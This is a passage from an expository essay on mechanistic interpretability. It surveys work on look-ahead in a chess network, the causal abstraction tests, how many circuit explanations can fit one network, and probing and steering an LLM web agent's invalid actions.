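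Other heads follow the moves of a particular piece, such as a knight or a rook. In the example, Jenner and colleagues stopped the rook heads from passing on information from h4, so the network could not use those heads to compute what a rook there would attack. This kind of ablation reduced the log odds by at least 1.5 in 60% of puzzles with more than three moves. Ablating heads for other pieces, or at a random square, had little effect.

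A probe predicted the square of the third move with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for the same probe on an untrained network. The task was easier than predicting play in general, because the probe received the location of the first move and the puzzles all had one clear best line that Leela had found.

The evidence for look-ahead in these puzzles is good, because decoding and several kinds of intervention give consistent results, but it may not extend to ordinary positions. The selection also favoured sacrifices. In 83% of the chosen puzzles, the opponent's reply lands on the same square as the first move, usually to capture the piece there, compared with 47% of the original puzzles. The effects were weaker in the remaining chosen puzzles. Jenner and colleagues say they do not know what algorithm the network uses and did not test whether it compares different lines of play.

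### Longer and alternative lines

Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, sorted puzzles by which of their moves land on the same square and extended the tests to the fifth and seventh moves, which are the player's own third and fourth. Patching the fifth move's square usually had a noticeable effect. A probe predicted the seventh move better than chance but with low accuracy, which suggests that the seventh move is near the limit of the network's look-ahead.

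The mechanism depends heavily on the kind of puzzle. The layer-12 head matters most when the opponent captures on the square the player just moved to and the player then moves elsewhere. It responds to this pattern whether it begins with the first move or the third, so the network seems to reuse one mechanism at different distances. When the first three moves all land on different squares, no single head has a strong effect. The layer-12 head also matters more in puzzles that end in checkmate, while another head in the same layer is more active in long puzzles that don't end in checkmate.

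To look for alternative lines, Cruz selected 609 puzzles in which Leela gave roughly equal probability to two good continuations. Disrupting the square of one line's third move often made the network more likely to choose the other line's first move. This should not happen if the network had settled on one line before looking ahead. The result is evidence that Leela processes both lines, but not that it works out where each one leads and compares the results.

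Patching the square of an opponent's reply had no significant direct effect when the reply landed on a square of its own, although probes could decode such replies. This fits less well with look-ahead, because a player who calculates has to consider the replies. Jenner and colleagues suggest that the replies in their puzzles may be obvious. Cruz says that his experiments cannot determine whether the network plans or uses sophisticated pattern matching. I think he is right, because a network could learn that a capture on g6 makes h4 important without representing the position after the capture.

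### A solution that the output drops

Even if the network does look ahead, it may not play a checkmate that its look-ahead has found. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) found thousands of puzzles in which this happens.

The logit lens shows which move the network would choose if it stopped after a given layer. It switches off the contributions of all later layers and passes the result to the usual output. Measured this way, the network's playing strength rose from a rating of 351 before the first layer to 1,670 after the second-to-last and 2,268 after the last. By the usual rating formula, the full network would score about 97% against the version without its last layer, so the last layer's changes normally improve play greatly.

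In some puzzles, however, a middle or late layer ranks the correct move first but the final output does not. Sandmann and colleagues call these forgotten puzzles. Using selection criteria like those of Jenner and colleagues, they found 8,648 of them, compared with 23,601 puzzles that the network solved. They also required the full network to find the player's later moves once the earlier ones had been played.

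The lens produces a separate choice for every layer, so one of them might be right by luck. The early layers favour aggressive moves, and 77% of the solutions are checks, so simply giving check would sometimes solve the puzzle. To find out whether look-ahead was involved, Sandmann and colleagues repeated the earlier tests on the forgotten puzzles. The square of the third move again had an unusually large effect. Removing the single attention weight in layer 12 again reduced the log odds of the correct move by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles. A probe could decode the third move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% for solved puzzles. The interventions had somewhat smaller effects than in solved puzzles, but the look-ahead mechanism was clearly operating.

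The network also has a value output, like KataGo's. In 97.0% of forgotten puzzles, this output rated the position after the correct move above the position after the move the network chose. To get these ratings, Sandmann and colleagues had to give the network each resulting position as a new input. The result therefore shows that the network can recognise the better position when that position is its input, but not that this evaluation was available when it chose the move.

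Most of the solutions are sacrifices (87%), and in 68% of cases the network plays a quiet move instead. Sandmann and colleagues suspected that the late layers have a learned preference for safety, and measured it with an older chess program's formulas for concepts such as king safety. For each layer, they averaged the change in a concept over all legal moves, weighted by the move's probability:

preference = Σ π(m) × (score after move m − score before)

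If a layer gives 70% probability to a move that improves king safety by 10 points and 30% to one that reduces it by 20, its preference for king safety is 7 − 6 = 1. The early and middle layers favoured attack, and the late layers moved towards defence.

They then steered the network by shifting its activations in the direction that reduces such a preference. The best setting applied the shift after the second-to-last layer and reduced the influence of the opponent's threats on the network's choice of moves. With this shift, the network solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. Among 10,000 ordinary puzzles, it solved 519 it had failed before and failed 129 it had solved before.

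This result supports the explanation, since random shifts helped much less, but it is not conclusive. With the same setting, the network also solved 34.4% of the puzzles that no layer had solved, where there was no solution to recover. Puzzles usually reward aggression, so making the network more aggressive would raise its score even if nothing had overridden a solution. Part of the 71.7% may come from this general effect. Sandmann and colleagues do not know how the network implements the preference.

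Training on the forgotten puzzles would have rewarded the correct moves rather than taught the network to avoid them. The network learns to imitate the results of Leela's search, and when Sandmann and colleagues ran that search on the puzzles, an average of 93.1% of its effort went to the correct move. Such positions probably never came up in training, so the network applied a preference that works well in ordinary games but not in these positions.

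These results are compatible with the claim by Jenner and colleagues that look-ahead matters in puzzles the network solves, but they show that a claim about a mechanism in one part of a network does not entail a claim about the rule its output follows. Of the forgotten puzzles, 45.6% end in checkmate, and about half of those are mates in two, which require only the three moves that look-ahead has been shown to cover. In those roughly 2,000 positions, someone who had correctly identified the mechanism would have predicted the wrong move. A wrong move also does not show that the network failed to compute the right one. Predicting the move would require knowing how the last layer weighs the result of look-ahead against everything else, and in most positions the last layer's adjustments make the network play better.

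## Whether an explanation from inside the network is unique and faithful

Examining a network's internals can settle some questions that behaviour leaves open, such as whether the van's network divides the fee by the weight or subtracts twice the weight from the fee. But researchers must still decide which activations count as the ratio or the difference. If nothing restricts that decision, several mechanisms may fit the same network, and the ambiguity that was in the choice of rule is now in the choice of how to map activations to concepts.

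### Swapping intermediate values

Causal abstraction is a formal way to state and test a claim about a network's mechanism. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) adapted it from the theory of causality. An algorithm is a causal abstraction of a network if each variable in the algorithm corresponds to a separate part of the network, and changing a variable always has the same effect on the output as making the corresponding change in the network. The network can have many more connections than the algorithm, as long as the effects match.

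The test is an interchange intervention, a form of activation patching in which a written algorithm predicts the result of every patch. Researchers run the network on a base input but replace the activations at a chosen location with those from a run on a source input. They then make the corresponding swap in the algorithm and compare the two outputs. The interchange intervention accuracy is the share of swaps in which the outputs agree.

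Geiger and colleagues' example is a network that adds three numbers. It might compute (a + b) + c or a + (b + c), and the output would always be the same. Suppose the base input is (1, 2, 3), which adds up to 6, and the source input is (4, 6, 9), which adds up to 19. The result of the swap depends on what the location holds:

| What the location holds | Output after the swap |
|---|---|
| a + b | (4 + 6) + 3 = 13 |
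| b + c | 1 + (6 + 9) = 16 |
| a + c | (4 + 9) + 2 = 15 |
| a + b + c | 19 |
| Nothing that affects the output | 6 |

An output of 13 supports the first grouping and counts against the second. But the swap can't distinguish the groupings if a and c change by the same amount. This happens in the example Geiger and colleagues use, (1, 2, 3) and (4, 5, 6), where both groupings give 12. With random digits from 0 to 9, it happens in 6.7% of pairs. There are only 1,000 possible inputs and a million ordered pairs, so researchers could test every pair.

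A swap can also show that the network does not use information a probe can read. The location that holds a + b may also contain a trace of c that a probe might decode. But if the output after the swap is 13, the source's value of 9 for c had no influence on it.

A network may hold different sums in different layers. *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, a 2025 paper, tested this on the language model GPT-2 small after training it to add three numbers from 1 to 10. For each layer, it compared five hypotheses: no numbers added yet, one of the three pairs added, or all three added. The paper uses this task to show the problems with abstractions that are only partly faithful.

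Geiger and colleagues applied the method to networks that predict whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. The sentences contained words such as "every", "some" and "not", and the correct answers came from a tree-shaped logical procedure. A network based on the language model BERT scored 88%, and swaps showed that its internals partly matched that procedure. A simpler recurrent network scored 46% and showed no such match.

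### Many explanations of one small network

*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) examined whether only one explanation passes the usual tests. The researchers trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. The network was small enough for them to list all its circuits, which are subnetworks that might be responsible for a behaviour.

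Eighty-five circuits in the network each computed XOR perfectly with the rest of the network removed. The neurons in each circuit could be interpreted as logic gates in 536 ways on average, for a total of 45,543 interpretations. A second test started from two candidate algorithms for XOR and searched for places in the network where every swap of activations had the effect the algorithm predicted. Both algorithms passed, with a combined total of 159 perfect mappings onto the network.

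The same activations can have more than one correct interpretation. Suppose a neuron's activation is 0.1 when both inputs are false, 0.5 when one is true and 0.9 when both are. The neuron computes OR if activations above 0.3 count as "true", but AND if only those above 0.7 do.

The median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000 as the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five. Training one network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, but only up to four gates. Selecting for simplicity also left more than one explanation.

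These counts exaggerate the disagreement. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) points out that adding a variable with no effect on the output produces another valid circuit, so many of the 85 may differ only trivially. The more serious result is that two different algorithms each passed every swap.

Checking that a circuit reproduces the network's output with everything else removed is also a weak test. In an example from *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), a network copies its input to two units, A and B, and outputs 1 if either unit is 1. A alone reproduces the behaviour, and so does B alone, so preferring smaller circuits doesn't help choose between them. When the input is 0, intervening to set either unit to 1 changes the output to 1, and only the circuit containing both units predicts this. If no such interventions are made, the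 paper recommends reporting all the circuits that fit.

Larger networks also have multiple circuits, but these may be different descriptions of one mechanism. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) studied how five language models, with 70 million to 1.4 billion weights, copy a sequence that appeared earlier in the text. They ran a standard circuit-finding program separately on groups of common and rare words, and obtained 75 circuits. The circuits for common and rare words had different connections, but connections found with one group also helped with the others. In all but the smallest model, the connections shared by most groups achieved at least 99% of the circuits' performance.

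Repeated runs on the same group of words also produced different circuits, so the program was probably choosing among interchangeable connections. As a control, Bayat Makou and colleagues trained small networks that did use different components for two rules, and their tests detected the difference. The tests could still have missed very small differences, or differences inside a component.

Whether a circuit is unique may also depend on the model's confidence. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tested every subset of selected groups of neurons in language models from three families. Alternative circuits were common when the model had low confidence in its answer and less common when its confidence was high.

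### How a flexible mapping can fit any algorithm

A network rarely keeps each variable in its own neurons. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) therefore introduced distributed alignment search, which looks for variables spread over many neurons. The method learns a rotation of the activations so that a variable can correspond to a direction in activation space. Researchers swap the values along that direction and then rotate back. Gradient descent adjusts the rotation to make the swaps have the predicted effects as often as possible.

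The rotation is a mapping between activations and variables, and a more flexible mapping can fit more algorithms. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proved that if the mapping can be any reversible function, every algorithm for a task is a causal abstraction of every network that solves it. The proof's main assumptions are that each input produces distinct activations in every layer, that some activations in each layer lead to each possible output, and that the network has enough neurons in the right order to match the algorithm's steps.

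In the network that adds three numbers, for example, a swap combines part of the source's activations with the rest of the base's, and this combination may never occur in normal operation. A flexible mapping can therefore assign it to any hidden state. One mapping supports (a + b) + c by assigning the combination to a state that leads to an output of 13, and another supports a + (b + c) by assigning it to a state that leads to 16. Both mappings do the arithmetic that the researcher attributes to the network.

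Sutter and colleagues tested this on sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the next word should be "Juana". Their candidate algorithm determines the order in which the names appear, then uses that order to choose the next name. With a flexible mapping, the algorithm achieved 100% interchange intervention accuracy on untrained language models with random weights. It could also fit small trained models that cannot do the task.

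### Restricting the mapping

One response is to allow only linear mappings, such as rotations. This has some justification, because later parts of a network can easily use linearly readable information. In Sutter and colleagues' experiment, the accuracy of linear mappings rose roughly in step with the model's own performance during training, but they say they have no formal argument for preferring linear mappings on that basis. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) notes that small recurrent networks can store sequences in clearly non-linear form, though it reports no known example of a causal variable stored this way in a pretrained large language model.

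Even linear mappings can create a variable that the network does not use. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a mapping that makes a verb's number depend on the subject's gender. Suppose one direction in the activations records gender, with −1 for "man" and +1 for "woman". An unrelated direction controls the verb, and higher values make a plural verb more likely. Its value is −1 for both words, since both are singular.

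Rotating the activations by 45 degrees gives new coordinates that are, apart from scale, the sum and difference of the old ones. "Man" has sum −2 and difference 0, and "woman" has sum 0 and difference 2. Copying only the sum from "woman" to "man" makes both the sum and the difference 0, so both old coordinates become 0. This raises the value along the verb direction from −1 to 0 and moves the model towards "are", although neither subject is plural and the model never uses gender to choose between "is" and "are".

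The 2026 paper found a less obvious case in two-digit addition. People learn at school to add 27 and 64 by adding the last digits, carrying 1 and then adding the tens. If the language model Llama 3.1 8B does the same, copying "no carry" from its computation of 18 + 11 into its computation of 27 + 64 should change its answer from 91 to 81. Earlier researchers had failed to find such a carry variable with rotations. A slightly more flexible linear mapping seemed to find one in a two-dimensional subspace of the activations.

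But removing that plane reduced the model's accuracy only from 99.1% to 98.8%, while removing random planes left it at 99.12% on average. The model therefore barely needs the supposed carry variable to add, although other components may have compensated for its removal. In a map of the plane, one direction separated sums with a carry from sums without one, while moving in a perpendicular direction changed the answer by 10. For a real grammatical dependence, such as that between "keys" and "are", the two corresponding directions were not perpendicular.

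### Predicting new cases

Another response is to test a mapping on inputs that were not used to fit it. One of the flexible mappings from 2025 had low accuracy on sentences containing names that had not appeared during fitting, which suggests that it had learned facts about particular names.

Testing an explanation on new inputs is not always enough, because the false gender and carry variables also worked on examples held out from fitting. A better test is to predict the result of a different kind of experiment. If the model used the carry variable to add, removing that variable should have harmed addition, but it hardly did. The repair of the Sokoban network was strong evidence for the same reason, since Taufeeque and colleagues had not fitted their account to the larger levels that the repaired network solved.

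Researchers can also accept several explanations and use whichever suits their purpose. Méloux and colleagues compare this to classical mechanics, which has two formulations that use different terms but make the same predictions. This seems right for someone who only wants to steer a model, provided the steering works. It is riskier for predicting behaviour in untested situations, where the explanations may give different predictions. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) adds that even perfect agreement under interventions need not show where in the network a variable is, which matters to anyone who wants to monitor or remove it.

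### Algorithms and collections of heuristics

Sometimes a network's internals show which of several possible algorithms it uses. In modular addition, numbers wrap around, so 11 + 3 is 2 on a 12-hour clock. *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Nanda et al., 2023) found that a small transformer solved such problems by placing numbers on circles and adding their angles. *The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong et al., 2023) found that some networks trained on the same task used a different method, based on the midpoint between two points on a circle.

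One way to add 2 and 4 on a 12-hour clock is to add their angles, 60 and 120 degrees, which gives 180 degrees, or 6 o'clock. Another is to take the midpoint of the straight line between the two numbers, which lies in the direction of 90 degrees, and double that angle. Both methods give the same answer here, but the midpoint method fails for numbers on opposite sides of the clock, such as 1 and 7, because their midpoint is the centre and has no direction. A network can compensate by using several circles with different spacings, but its confidence may still vary with the distance between the numbers. This variation can help identify the method even when every answer is correct.

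A network may also have no single procedure of this kind. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin et al., 2025) argues that language models do arithmetic with many heuristics that respond to patterns in the inputs or the result. For 47 + 36, one heuristic might favour answers from 80 to 89 and another answers ending in 3, and only 83 satisfies both. Heuristics that together covered every case would give the same answers as the school method, but an incomplete set should fail where the patterns it relies on are weak or conflict. If Llama adds this way, that would explain why rotations could not find a carry variable.

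Sasaki, Kamoda and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics*, tested a similar idea with questions such as "Which is larger, 110 cm or 1.2 m?" They tested seven language models and found that accuracy was high for very different quantities but dropped sharply for similar ones. The correct answer depends on the sign of

log r₁ − log r₂ + log s₁ − log s₂

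where r is the number and s the size of the unit. For the example, the two numbers contribute +1.96 and the units −2, so the total is −0.04 and 1.2 m is slightly larger.

Like the sum of three numbers, this expression can be grouped in different ways. A model could convert each quantity to a common scale and compare the results, or it could compare the numbers and the units separately and combine the two differences. Using distributed alignment search on Qwen3-4B, Sasaki and colleagues found that swaps based on the separate differences had the predicted effect more often at every layer they report. Both groupings give the correct answer if the model computes them exactly, so the swaps are evidence of which grouping the model uses, but weaker evidence that it uses heuristics.

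The case for heuristics depends more on surrogates that predict how strongly the model prefers one answer. The table shows how much of the variation in preference each surrogate explained for metric lengths.

| Information given to the surrogate | All questions | Nearly equal quantities |
|---|---|---|
| The exact total | 69.0% | 2.2% |
| The exact differences in number and unit | 71.2% | 6.3% |
| Only which number and which unit is larger | 81.7% | 76.3% |

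The crude information predicts the model's preferences much better than the exact values when the quantities are close. This is good evidence that the model does not rely only on exact conversion, but it does not show that the model combines two cues. When two nearly equal lengths have different units, the larger number always has the smaller unit, so both cues contain the same information. A simple preference for answers in larger or smaller units could produce the same result. Sasaki and colleagues acknowledge that their analyses do not "uniquely identify the computational mechanisms" or completely rule out other explanations.

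### What the internals reveal about an agent's failures

In a late 2026 survey, Barez and colleagues write that the scope and standards of mechanistic interpretability are still evolving. They distinguish ambitious research, which aims to understand a network completely, from pragmatic research, which aims to intervene usefully on particular safety problems. Complete explanations are easier when researchers can keep the network simple. For example, Levine, van Dijk and Kay (2026) designed the small networks in *AutoHebb* partly to make them easier to analyse, and report reverse-engineering them into explicit algorithms.

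In *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?*, Aghzal, Geva and colleagues (2026) applied mechanistic interpretability tools to a more realistic problem. They had the language model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct carry out tasks on live websites, choosing each action from a list of those available on the page. Of the 2,071 actions it chose, 32.6% were not on the list. For example, when asked to find a used Tesla, it tried to type into a search box that wasn't available, although it could have clicked a "Shop" link.

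A probe could predict these errors before the model wrote anything. Given a random invalid action and a random valid one, it rated the invalid one as more likely to be an error 80% of the time. Shifting the model's activations along a probe's direction as the model began to specify an action's target corrected 85% of the invalid actions and made 7% of the valid ones invalid. At those rates, the share of invalid actions would fall from about 33% to 10%.

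The shift became much less effective when Aghzal and colleagues presented the same list of actions in a different format. The direction therefore depended at least partly on the format, and was not a general representation of "this action does not exist".

Their attempts to find the components responsible were less successful. The best combination of changes to attention heads and other layers corrected only 8.9% of the errors. Some changes to single components produced invalid actions, but these were often meaningless strings, unlike the plausible search boxes the model normally invented. The errors probably depend on many components together.

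It was also hard to construct the pairs of inputs that patching needs. When Aghzal and colleagues removed the model's chosen action from the list, the model made an invalid choice only 38% of the time, and the two runs soon became too different to compare. The model's source of information also varied from case to case, since damaging its internal representation of the list had little effect when the same action also appeared in the record of its earlier steps.

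Aghzal and colleagues conclude that the tools could detect and redirect the agent's decision but could not explain how the agent made it. The practical benefit is also modest here, because an invalid action is by definition absent from the list, and a few lines of ordinary code could catch every one before it reached the website. Steering also produces a replacement action, but that action may be wrong for the task even if it exists on the page.
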